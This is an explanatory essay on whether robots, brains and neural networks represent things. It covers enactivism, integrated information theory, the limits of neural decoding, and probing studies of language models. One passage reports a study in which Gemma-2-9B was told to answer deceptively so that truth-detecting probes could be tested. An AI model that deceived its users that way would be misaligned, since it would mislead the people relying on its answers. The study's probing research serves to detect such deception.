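| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first input alone doesn't help predict the output, because each of its values occurs once with output 1 and once with output 0. The second input helps only slightly. The output is 1 in two of the three cases where the second input is 2, and in one of the three cases where it is 1. The difference between the two inputs always determines the output, which is 1 when they differ by 1 and 0 when they differ by 0 or 2.

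In the table, Clark and Thornton have calculated the difference between the two inputs. A network that receives only the inputs could get all six cases right by memorising them, since the table contains every combination of 1, 2 and 3 with 1 and 2. The difference would then be a researcher's description of a pattern in the network's answers. If the network also reliably answered 1 to new pairs that differ by 1, such as 4 and 3, this would be some evidence that it was computing the difference or something equivalent.

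The circling robot also involves a difference, between the speeds of its wheels. Pfeifer and Scheier write that "we can compute" how fast the robot turns by subtracting one speed from the other, and their graph shows the result. The robot's turning rate depends on this difference whether or not anyone calculates it. But the robot's learning process received the two speeds separately, so it could use the difference only if it gave them opposite effects. A network can easily learn to do this, but the graph doesn't show that this one did.

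They also calculated how many dimensions they needed to describe the variation in the robot's infrared readings. The number was four for readings from random fixed positions, like those in Nolfi's first experiment. It fell to two as the robot approached an object and to one as it circled. They point out that the robot's movements also produce correlations that anyone can calculate and that the robot could in principle pick up. However, this doesn't mean that the robot uses them.

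Clark and Thornton were more interested in systems that use what they have already learned to recode new inputs. This recoding happens inside the system, and its result is a natural candidate for a representation. In the robots, movement carried out part of the transformation. Pfeifer and Scheier chose the processes that made their robot circle, whereas Nolfi and Beer chose only how to score their agents and let the movements evolve. None of these agents needed an observer to make its readings easier to use.

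### A robot that keeps track of its place

These robots refute the general claim that an agent must represent objects as cubes or cylinders to gather them or stay near them. They don't show that animals and people manage without representations, because researchers choose tasks for such robots that a very simple mechanism might be able to perform, and many things people do are too complex for that.

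Pfeifer and Scheier apply the argument to people. In one experiment, infants learn where objects are and develop a bias towards reaching for one place. The bias disappears if someone attaches a weight to the infant's arm, or if the infant is upright instead of sitting. Pfeifer and Scheier conclude that the bias comes from the physical dynamics of reaching and that there seems to be no internal representation of a decision. But they also report that the bias is stronger the more often an infant has reached for that place, so something, most likely in the infant's nervous system, must carry a trace of the earlier reaches, even if it isn't a record of a decision.

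Some evolved robots develop internal states that correspond to things around them. Nolfi describes one that he and Gigliotta reported in 2008. It travelled repeatedly round a small maze, following the walls. At some point a black disk appeared on the floor for a limited time. Afterwards, the robot had to switch on a signal each time it returned to where the disk had been.

The robot had two internal neurons whose states changed slowly. Each kind of sensory reading, such as a light ahead or a wall on the right, pulled them towards a different resting point, but the reading always changed before they reached it. Their states therefore depended on what the robot had recently sensed, for how long and in what order. When Gigliotta and Nolfi plotted the two neurons' states over about five laps, the states formed a loop in which different points corresponded to different places in the maze. Nolfi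 calls this a spatial representation.

The plot alone is an observer's interpretation of the robot's internal states, but the task gives some reason to think that the robot used them. Different stretches of wall can produce the same sensory readings, so the robot needed some trace of where it had been to signal at the right time.

Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, had already argued that many cases fall between agents that only react and agents that represent. Some agents store what they have just done, and this record indirectly carries information about their surroundings as long as they keep behaving in their usual way. The maze robot seems to be one of these. If someone picked it up and put it down in another corridor, its neurons would for a while still match its old location, and it might signal in the new corridor by mistake.

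## Whether a point of view requires life or consciousness, from the 2000s

Nolfi's maze robot had nothing to lose if it lost track of its place. At worst, the experimenters would have given it a lower score and bred from a different robot. By the 2000s several researchers, some of whom built such robots, had come to think that the field was missing systems with something to lose. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argued that a system has a point of view only if it has to keep itself in existence. The "enactive" approach in their title grew out of Varela's work with Maturana. Other philosophers and neuroscientists hold that a point of view depends on experience.

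### Sensors, motors and nothing to lose

Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs meant to encode hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think it is at best a metaphor to say that the robot wants to drink, because only an observer gives the inputs that meaning. They make the same objection to any "value system" that a designer adds to a robot to reward or discourage certain actions, because such a system only complicates the route from sensors to motors.

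The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been more pessimistic. He thought that things could matter to a machine as they matter to us only if its program included a detailed model of a body very like ours, and he considered building such a model hopeless. Froese and Ziemke replied that researchers could look for whatever makes things matter to the simplest organisms instead of copying a human body.

They found a suggestion in the work of Hans Jonas, who had asked whether a target-seeking torpedo has purposes. The torpedo can detect a ship and steer towards it, but Jonas thought that a purpose also requires a "center of concern" between sensing and moving. He reasoned that a machine such as a torpedo still exists when it isn't running, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps going. A bacterium, for example, dies and soon falls apart if its chemistry stops for good.

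### From staying alive to making sense

The enactive argument starts from the fact that a living cell produces itself. Reactions inside the cell make its membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting apart, so the reactions can continue. Maturana and Varela called this autopoiesis. Froese and Ziemke use a broader term, constitutive autonomy, for any network of interdependent processes that together maintain a distinct unit, which would otherwise disintegrate.

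The cell can cease to exist, so some events are good for it and others are bad. Nobody outside the cell has to choose this standard, whereas a thermostat's owner chooses its target temperature.

Di Paolo pointed out that the standard is still very crude, since it only separates what kills the cell from what doesn't. Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units, and the store has dropped from 50 to 40. A cell that merely produces itself carries on as before until the store reaches 10. A cell with what Di Paolo called adaptivity registers that it is moving towards the limit and responds, for example by swimming elsewhere. For this cell, 40 and falling is worse than 40 and rising. The philosopher Thompson (2011) says that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and more is better than less, but that self-production alone doesn't fully explain this.

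Sucrose is food only for something that can live on it. Enactivists therefore say that a bacterium "makes sense" of its surroundings, and Thompson identifies this sense-making with cognition. Froese and Ziemke add that our thoughts are about things because those things matter to us, not because an inner content matches the outer world. So they would accept that sucrose means something to the bacterium, but not that the bacterium contains a representation of it.

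The enactivist argument depends mostly on the step from "this event threatens the cell's existence" to "this event matters to the cell". A biochemist can check whether a cell rebuilds its membrane and whether it changes course when its energy runs low, but no further measurement shows that the cell is concerned about the outcome. Bickhard's candle flame also keeps itself going, but few people think that a draught matters to it. Enactivists can answer that a flame doesn't monitor its own condition, but a critic can ask why monitoring should turn a threat into a concern.

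Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that their conclusion doesn't follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. They also point out, as von Uexküll did, that we know from our own lives what it is for things to matter, and that we recognise other animals as subjects too. This argument from experience is persuasive for dogs but much less so for bacteria.

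Even sympathetic readers have found this step unclear. Barrett argues that an influential paper by Andreas Weber and Varela left the nature of value ambiguous, and that later work on adaptivity did not resolve this. Maturana and Varela had originally described self-production without appealing to purposes. *Living systems*, which compares their approach with the enactive one, asks whether living things differ so much from the rest of nature that scientists must describe them in terms of purpose and value.

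### What an artificial system would need

Pfeifer had advised designers to keep their own perspective separate from the robot's. Froese and Ziemke worry that the robot may not have one. They think we should speak of a perspective *for* a system only if the system generates its own identity, as a cell does. To make sense of its surroundings, the system must also regulate its interactions with them to stay within limits set by its own need to keep itself going.

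One objection is that engineers can also build machines that keep certain variables within limits. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagined a robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off, and they were willing to call it cognitive. Froese and Ziemke reply that we could require the robot to stay on the left half of the table. Crossing the middle would then be a failure, but only for the experimenter. Their reply works against arbitrary rules, but the edge of the table isn't arbitrary in the same way, because a robot that falls off may break regardless of what the experimenter thinks.

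Some of Di Paolo's own simulated robots are a harder case. He evolved them to approach lights and to keep the firing rate of each artificial neuron within a certain range. Whenever a neuron left the range, its incoming connections changed. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robots turned away from the lights, which pushed their neurons out of range, and the connections kept changing until the neurons were stable again. Some of the robots ended up approaching lights again, although they had never encountered swapped sensors during their evolution.

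Froese and Ziemke admire this result but don't think the limits are the robot's own. Only the way the robot evolved connected its neurons' range with its behavior toward lights, so the neurons could have returned to their range while the robot went on avoiding lights. But natural selection also connected a bacterium's swimming with its survival. The remaining difference is that a bacterium that fails for long enough stops existing, while the robot stays the same robot.

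EcoBot-II, a real robot, comes closer to having something at stake. It gets its power from living microbes that digest food in its fuel cells. If it could find enough food by itself, its movements would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would keep it moving. Froese and Ziemke suggest that the self-sustaining unit would then be this cycle rather than the robot, whose hardware would survive the death of its microbes.

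This suggestion gives the observer a role again. Froese and Ziemke say that whether a system counts as autonomous can depend on which components and processes someone picks out, and they accept this, requiring autonomy only "at some level of description". A defender could adapt Dennett's answer about gliders in the Game of Life and say that an observer chooses where to look for a self-sustaining cycle but doesn't determine whether one exists.

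In 2009, Froese and Ziemke knew of no artificial system that met both of their requirements. The closest were simulated cells. In Bourgine and Stewart's model, pieces of the membrane decay and leave holes. Raw material enters from outside, and the membrane helps turn it into a substance that is trapped inside and plugs the holes. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a cell whose membrane could also shift position. The membrane broke and mended more often on the side facing away from the raw material, so the cell crept towards the material, although it had no sensor and no rule for doing so. But the cell didn't regulate its own movement. Searle remarked that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and enactivists also disagree about whether a simulated cell produces itself.

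Metabolism may not be the only way to meet the requirements. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, considers whether habits could be autonomous identities above the level of the organism. A habit has a precarious existence of its own if it disappears when its owner stops exercising it, and a robot could have habits without being alive.

### Why needs may not settle what a state is about

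Suppose that sugar matters to a bacterium, and that some internal state keeps it swimming in the same direction while the sugar around it increases. An experimenter adds a molecule that the bacterium can't digest and that its receptors can't distinguish from sugar. The bacterium swims towards the molecule and starves.

The bacterium's need for energy explains why this outcome is bad for it, but doesn't settle whether its state meant "food" or "molecule that fits this receptor". Millikan and Neander have the same disagreement about the frog, and adding that the frog wants to live doesn't resolve it. Froese and Ziemke can accept this because they don't think cognition depends on inner content, but then their argument supports attributing a point of view to a system only in the sense that it has needs.

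Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for a standard of error in how an agent's activities fit together. On their account, each way of acting presupposes others, and an agent fails when its actions and goals become uncoordinated. They apply this to infants who keep reaching for the place where an object used to be. The error is then a conflict within the infant's own activity, so we can identify it without referring to survival or evolution. This could give the infant a standard of its own, but someone would still have to show that the standard determines what the infant's states represent.

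### Meaning as experience

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that the most basic kind of meaning comes from experience itself, not from having needs. In a 2002 essay, the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that some mental states are about things purely because of what it is like to have them.

Suppose someone seems to see a picture hanging crooked. The experience presents the world in a certain way, so it is accurate if there is a crooked picture there and inaccurate if there isn't. Someone else could have the same experience while a computer stimulated their brain. They would be wrong about the picture, but their experience would still present a crooked picture, without any interpreter having to assign it that content. Horgan and Tienson extended the idea to thought, arguing that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about collections of rabbit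 parts, even though the rabbits and the parts are always found together.

This would solve a problem that many theories based on correlation or function could not, since a state could represent one thing rather than another even if the two always occur together. But it applies only to systems that have experience, and it gives an outsider no way to find out what a state represents. If there is something it is like to be a frog, the frog's experience may settle whether it sees a fly or a small dark thing, but a biologist can't check because they can't have that experience.

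In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), Angela Mendelovici argues that tracking theories, such as Dretske's, often assign the wrong content to mental states. When someone looks at a blue cup, their visual state may reliably track how the cup's surface reflects light, but the experience presents simply blue, not a pattern of reflected wavelengths. If surfaces don't have that simple colour, everyone's colour vision is reliable but wrong. A defender of tracking can reply that the experience represents the reflectance without revealing its nature, much as people could think about water before they knew any chemistry.

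### What integrated information theory computes

In his integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi also identifies meaning with experience, but he proposes to calculate it. He starts from features he takes every experience to have, such as being unified and specific, and looks for physical systems whose causes and effects have matching features.

The theory's calculation begins with a table of how likely each next state of a system would be if someone put the system into each of its possible states. The next step is to find the set of units that forms the most unified whole, by comparing how much power over its own states each set would lose from the least damaging cut through it. Two unconnected circuits would lose nothing if someone separated them, so they don't form a whole.

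Within the chosen set, called a complex, each group of units in its current state makes some earlier and later states of the complex more likely than others. If the group does this in a way that its parts don't do separately, its cause and effect count as a "distinction". Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap are linked by a "relation". According to the theory, all the distinctions and relations together form a structure that is identical to the experience and to what the experience means to the subject.

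In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) applied this to two simulated networks, B1 and B2, each with 13 units. Eight units copied the input from eight sensors, four detectors each switched on for certain patterns across five of the copying units, and a top unit usually switched on if any detector did. The networks differed only in which patterns their detectors responded to.

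| Pattern | Detector in B1 | Detector in B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 01110 | On | On |
| 01100 or 00110 | On | Off |
| 00100 | Off | On |

Mayner and colleagues designed the network B1 to detect "segments", meaning two or three neighbouring active units, and the network B2 to detect "centered odds", meaning one or three. When they presented an input containing 01110, each of B1's 13 units was in the same state as its counterpart in B2, so someone who recorded only this activity could not have told the networks apart. But the calculation gave the two networks different structures, because their detectors would have responded differently to other patterns. On this theory, the same activity meant a segment to B1 and a centered odd to B2.

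This is why, according to the theory, meaning doesn't depend on an outside observer's decoding. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, contrast integrated information theory with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures statistical dependence between a source and a target. Suppose one unit drives two others that have no effect on each other. An observer can predict either of the two from the other, so each carries information about the other in Shannon's sense. But the correlation has no meaning according to integrated information theory, because neither unit affects the other. A code also needs someone to interpret it, whereas the structure is supposed to be the meaning already.

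Mayner and colleagues consider the outside world only when they measure how far a stimulus caused the current state. They compare the probability *p* of the state given that stimulus with its average probability *q* over all possible stimuli. When the stimulus makes the state more likely, the "triggering coefficient" is log₂(*p*/*q*) divided by log₂(1/*q*). For example, if a detector's average probability of being on is a quarter and a certain stimulus raises it to a half, the coefficient is log₂2 divided by log₂4, or 0.5. The coefficient would be close to zero in a dream, but the dream would mean just as much to the dreamer.

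Mayner and colleagues also gave B1 the pattern 01110 in three environments. In the first, a process regularly produced three-unit segments. In the second, two shorter segments happened to overlap, and in the third, the pattern arose from random noise. B1's state and structure were the same each time, although only the first environment contained a process that a three-unit segment could refer to. They conclude that an experience relates to its surroundings more as an adaptation than as a representation. The theory therefore gives a system meaning of its own but doesn't explain how that meaning could be wrong, which most philosophers want a theory of representation to explain.

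The account also still relies partly on an observer. Mayner and colleagues call B1's structure "segment" because they built B1 to find segments. They would say the word only describes a meaning that is already there, but nobody can compare the structure of a 13-unit network with the experience it is supposed to be. The full calculation was too large even for these networks, so they computed a representative part of it and assumed that the networks were sufficiently unified.

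The theory also implies that B1 and B2 have different experiences when they receive 01110, even though they are doing the same thing at that moment. Their experiences differ only because of responses that neither is making. Maudlin's argument about unused connections was meant to make this consequence implausible.

### Must meaning be conscious?

According to Mayner and colleagues, computers aren't organised internally in a way that produces much integrated information, so nothing would mean anything to a computer even if it behaved exactly as we do. In *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, Masi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without using their calculation. Masi argues that machines can have operational competence with meanings, but that understanding what something means plausibly requires consciousness. A body, cameras and human feedback may improve a machine's competence,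 but in Masi's view they don't explain why a symbol should become meaningful for a subject.

In one example, Masi uses the drawing that people see either as a vase or as two faces. The ink stays the same, so Masi infers that the meaning comes from a mind. The example shows that the ink doesn't determine the interpretation. But a program without experience could also switch between classifying the drawing as a vase and as faces, so Masi needs a further argument to show that the interpreter must be conscious.

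Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness wouldn't be enough. Someone who can't read Egyptian hieroglyphs may be fully conscious of copying them, but the signs mean something only to an Egyptologist. Krzanowski concludes that a system must also have states that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. This is compatible with Masi's view, since consciousness could be necessary without being sufficient. A defender of phenomenal intentionality would add that the copier's experience is still about the shapes on the page. The example shows that a conscious being can produce signs it doesn't understand, but not that its experiences could have no content.

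Unconscious perception is a more direct challenge to the claim that meaning requires consciousness. If an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, a person usually sees only one at a time. Mayner and colleagues accept that the unseen picture can still cause activity throughout the visual system. On Millikan's or Neander's theory, this activity can represent the unseen picture if it has the right function. On integrated information theory, it means nothing to the person unless it contributes to the experience. Both sides can accept the same recordings of brain activity but disagree about whether a state can have content for part of a person without meaning anything to the person as a whole.

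### Content and interests

These theories also bear on which systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. Froese and Ziemke mention ethics only briefly, saying that theories of agency affect how people understand themselves. But on their account, a cell that produces itself without regulating its behaviour has something to lose, even though it doesn't make sense of anything. If having something to lose is enough for having interests, a system can have interests without content.

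On a theory like Shea's, a robot could acquire states with content by learning, even if nothing was good or bad for it, so having content would not be enough for having interests.

Many philosophers think that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests that matter morally, so we have no duty to feed a bacterium that needs sugar. If they are right, a theory that ties meaning to experience links content more closely to moral status, but the two remain distinct. Mayner and colleagues describe watching television noise as the experience of a flickering canvas with hardly any further meaning. A system that never experienced anything else, and neither liked nor disliked it, would have content but perhaps no interests. Conversely, if a pain can hurt without being about anything, a creature that felt only such pains would have an interest in their stopping, even though none of its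 states represented anything.

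## Decoding a system's states from outside, in brains and neural networks, from the 2000s

Mayner and colleagues knew what the detectors in B1 responded to because they had built the network. Nobody has a design for a brain, and engineers who train a large neural network don't choose what its individual units will respond to. Researchers can still record the activity inside either kind of system and look for patterns that accompany things in the world. Since the 2000s, they have often used a second program to find these patterns, which neuroscientists call a decoder and AI researchers call a probe.

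### How to train a decoder

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe an experiment in which a volunteer in a brain scanner looks at striped patterns, each tilted at one of two angles. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures a signal related to blood flow in each. The researchers pick out, say, 100 voxels in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each viewing gives them a list of 100 numbers.

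A linear decoder multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "left" or "right" depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers use some of the recordings, along with the correct answers, to adjust the weights. They test the decoder on the remaining recordings, then repeat the process with different recordings held back. If the decoder does reliably better than chance, the activity carries information about the angle.

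A decoder can find information that is lost in an average. If two voxels give 6 and 4 for one angle and 4 and 6 for the other, their average is 5 both times, but subtracting the second from the first gives 2 for one angle and −2 for the other. James Haxby and colleagues left out the small area that neuroscientists had thought of as the brain's specialised module for faces, and could still tell from recordings of the surrounding cortex when someone was looking at a face.

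The experimenters supply the correct answers, since they know what was on the screen. A decoder's "left" and "right" are therefore the experimenters' categories, and its success doesn't show that the brain sorts the patterns the same way or uses the differences the decoder found.

### Two bits and one output

An observer can decode information from a system's memory that the system doesn't use. For example, a system might have only two bits of memory, *a* and *b*. A random process sets each bit to 0 or 1 independently, and the system then outputs *a* without using *b*.

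| *a* | *b* | Output | Does *a* differ from *b*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

An experimenter who records both bits can train a linear probe that reads *b* perfectly, with a weight of 1 on *b* and 0 on *a*, even though *b* has no effect on what the system does.

No linear probe can detect whether bit *a* differs from bit *b*. Such a probe multiplies each bit by a weight and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. Each weight must exceed *t* for the probe to output "yes" when only that bit is 1, and *t* must be at least 0 for it to output "no" when both bits are 0. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds *t*, so the probe wrongly outputs "yes" when both bits are 1. A nonlinear probe can calculate *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. This probe is always right, even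 though nothing in the system itself does the calculation.

To find out what the system uses, the experimenter has to change the bits.

| Intervention | Does the answer to "does *a* differ from *b*?" change? | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip *a* | Yes | Yes |
| Flip *b* | Yes | No |
| Flip both | No | Yes |

The other two rows show that the system doesn't use the difference between the bits. Someone who only flipped *a* might conclude that it does, since the difference and the output changed together.

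The bits' independence also matters. If *b* matched *a* on 90 percent of trials, a probe for *b* would predict the system's output 90 percent of the time, but flipping *b* would still not change that output.

### The experimenter and the cortex as receivers

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argued that much of neuroscience asks how an experimenter can interpret brain activity, when it should ask how the rest of the brain can. They called these two approaches "experimenter-as-receiver" and "cortex-as-receiver". Their simplest example is a thermostat whose temperature gauge sends a current to a heater. In one design the heater stays on as long as the current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater on if it was off, and off if it was on. An engineer who measures only the current can't tell what it will make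 the heater do.

In the brain, a decoder can combine signals from all of V1, but each cell in V2, the next stage of processing, receives input from only a small part of V1. Probably no V2 cell, therefore, could use the pattern that the decoder uses.

V1 also contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places. An observer can use the map to work out where something is, but de-Wit and colleagues ask how the closeness of two neurons in V1 could affect cells elsewhere. They point to DF, a brain-damaged patient who has such a map but is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to one another. This shows that the map isn't enough for such judgements, though a healthy brain may still use it.

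They also concluded that "there is no such thing as objective information", because information requires a receiver. This goes further than their examples support. In the two-bit system, *b* carries one bit of information by Shannon's measure, whether or not anything receives it. But their distinction still holds, because that information is available to the experimenter and the system doesn't use it. They accepted that the experimenter is sometimes the right receiver, as when doctors use a scanner to check whether a patient in a coma is conscious.

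### The decoder's dictum and its defenders

Ritchie and colleagues gave the name "decoder's dictum" to the principle that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They found the principle in both individual studies and reviews, and argued that it is false because researchers rarely know what information a decoder is using.

Even the decoding of angles from V1 is hard to explain. Neurons there that prefer the same angle sit together in columns, but a typical voxel is too large to isolate a single column. The decoder might be using voxels that contain slightly more cells for one angle than another, gradual changes in preference across the whole map, or a response to the edges of the pattern. So even where neurons are known to respond to angle, a decoder may identify the angle from something else.

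Decoding can also mislead researchers about what each brain area does. In one study, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 but only 65 percent from V5, an area specialised for motion. In another, researchers couldn't decode a face's identity from scans of an area in the macaque brain, even though recordings from single neurons there showed that identity strongly affects their firing.

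The main defence of the dictum is that a linear decoder does roughly what a neuron does. A neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and fires if the total is high enough. So if a linear decoder can read something from a pattern of activity, a single neuron that received the whole pattern could read it too. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit define a property as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of the neurons' activities is enough to read it.

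This is a good reason not to use nonlinear decoders, and it would exclude "*a* differs from *b*" in the two-bit system, but not *b*, which a linear probe reads perfectly. The defence shows at most that a neuron could use the information if it were connected to all the right cells. Ritchie and colleagues add that linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit almost any difference between two sets of recordings.

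Defenders can also look for decoded information that predicts behaviour. In a study by Mark Williams and colleagues, people judged which of three kinds of shape they had seen. The researchers could decode the shape from several areas, but the decoder's mistakes tended to match the person's only in the lateral occipital cortex. This is better evidence than decoding alone, but it doesn't exclude the case in which *b* usually matches *a*. The information in an area may be correlated with whatever the brain uses to make the judgement, without being used itself.

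A third defence is that measuring information is useful even when nobody knows what the brain does with it. The neuroscientist David Cox pointed out that the retina's output contains everything about a scene that the visual system can act on, and later processing can only lose some of it. Measuring the information at one stage therefore shows the most that later stages could get from it. But Cox concluded that the problem of vision is the format of the information, not the amount. The retina's output carries enough information to identify a friend's face, but few people would say that the retina represents who the friend is.

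In 2019 the neuroscientist Romain Brette objected to the metaphor of a neural code. He argued that when experimenters say a neuron codes for something, their claim usually depends on experimental conditions that the neuron's firing doesn't convey. For example, a neuron might fire 20 times a second for a bright vertical line, and 10 times a second for either a dim vertical line or a bright tilted one. An experimenter who shows only bright lines can decode the angle, but another cell receives only the spikes, and 10 a second could come from either line. Brette also argued that a code informs only someone who already knows what its signals refer to, and that the brain, unlike the experimenter, lacks this knowledge.

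Defenders of neural coding can answer the first point by considering more than one neuron. If a second neuron prefers tilted lines, the pair might fire at 20 and 10 for a bright vertical line, 10 and 5 for a dim vertical line, and 10 and 20 for a bright tilted one. The ratio of the two rates then gives the angle whatever the brightness. This doesn't answer the second point, because it doesn't explain what makes the ratio about angles for the brain.

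Experiments that change brain activity come closer to finding the brain's own use of a signal. De-Wit and colleagues praise one that recorded from two visual areas, V1 and V4, at the same time. Signals travelled from V1 to V4 in high-frequency activity and back in low-frequency activity. When the researchers induced high-frequency activity in V1, activity in V4 increased, so they had identified a signal and its receiver, but not what the signal was about.

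### Control tasks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network exactly and change any of them, so they can test a probe's results much more thoroughly than in a brain. But first they had to deal with the possibility that a probe learns its task from the correct answers it receives in training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers had trained probes to read a word's part of speech from these numbers, choosing among 45 labels such as noun or verb. Hewitt and Liang designed a second task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random. "Dog" might always get label 17, whatever the sentence. A probe can do this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity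 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe was almost as good at the meaningless task as at the real one, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words were easier to recognise from the first layer's activations.

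*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether success on random labels depends only on the probe. It tested a probing method that scored 74.48 percent on such labels. That score would have made the method the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by training language models further with rewards assigned at random, so that no improvement could come from information in the rewards about which answers were right. However, this tests what a model can easily learn to do, not what a particular state stands for.

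The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes a property, but the network may not use that property. A control task would expose a probe that had memorised its labels, but not the linear probe for *b*, which has memorised nothing and reads a bit that is present in the network.

### Removing what a probe reads

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the next step, in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the direction in a network's activity that carried a property, deleted that direction and measured how much the network's performance changed. They found that how well a probe can read a property doesn't necessarily match how much the network depends on it.

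Several studies from 2026 examined this gap. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers could also calculate the depth at each point, which is the number of brackets still open. In this string, the depth goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

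A probe could read the depth from the networks' activity. On harder versions of the task, its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.67, but removing the directions that carried depth didn't reduce the networks' accuracy. Sharma and colleagues then blocked the link that carries information from an opening bracket to the position of its matching closing bracket. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

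Further tests indicated that the networks did use depth, since the directions carrying it helped determine which earlier bracket a network linked to. A network can use a state without needing it, much as a plane with two engines uses both but can fly on one. So if removing a state changes nothing, the system may not use it, or it may have a backup.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into contributions from a large set of learned features, with only a few active at a time. They ranked the 16,384 features twice, once by how closely they matched what the probe reads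 and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number removed |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe had the largest effect on the probe's output. Tiwari and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they ranked the features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller in this test. Removing the shared features changed 12.2 percent of the model's answers, compared with 8.5 percent for the probe-only features and 1 percent for random features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model, but the probe was a poor guide to which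 features affected it most.

The gap between reading a model's states and changing its predictions through them also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether researchers could identify the broader category something belongs to from a model's activity, and then edit that activity to change the model's predictions. Both worked fairly well in two Llama models. In Qwen3 14B, reading the category often worked reasonably well, but editing had little effect.

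### Probes with the wrong label

A probe can also track something other than what its name suggests. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, illustrates this with two equally accurate probes. Suppose one probe gives a restaurant review 1 if the service was good and 0 if it was bad. A second probe does the same but adds 0.5 if the food was good. Reviews with good service then score at least 1 on the second probe, and those with bad service score at most 0.5. Both probes therefore separate good service from bad perfectly, but only the second one's score changes when someone rewrites the remarks about the food.

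Klein found the same thing in probes of real language models. In the training data, the verdicts on food and service matched 90 percent of the time. Rewriting only the food remarks moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the usual gap between good and bad service, among probes of Qwen2.5-7B whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. The systematic effect was much smaller when food and service were uncorrelated in training. These tests examine what a probe's score tracks in the text, not how the model uses that information, so an observer can be wrong about what the probe measures even before making any claim about the model.

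Comparing the accuracies of different probes can also be misleading. In *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), probes of a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so this gap doesn't show that the speaker's identity plays a larger part in the model's activity. Shen and colleagues propose reversing the probe, so that it predicts the model's activity from the speaker, the sound and other features. They then leave out one feature at a time and see how much worse the prediction gets. This also helps with correlated features, such as a word and its part of speech. But the method doesn't change anything in the model, so it can't show what the model uses.

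### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of the same kind as GPT-2, an early language model, on lists of moves such as "A4" and "H6". They gave it no information about the board, the discs or the rules. Most of their tests used a network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. This network only had to predict legal next moves.

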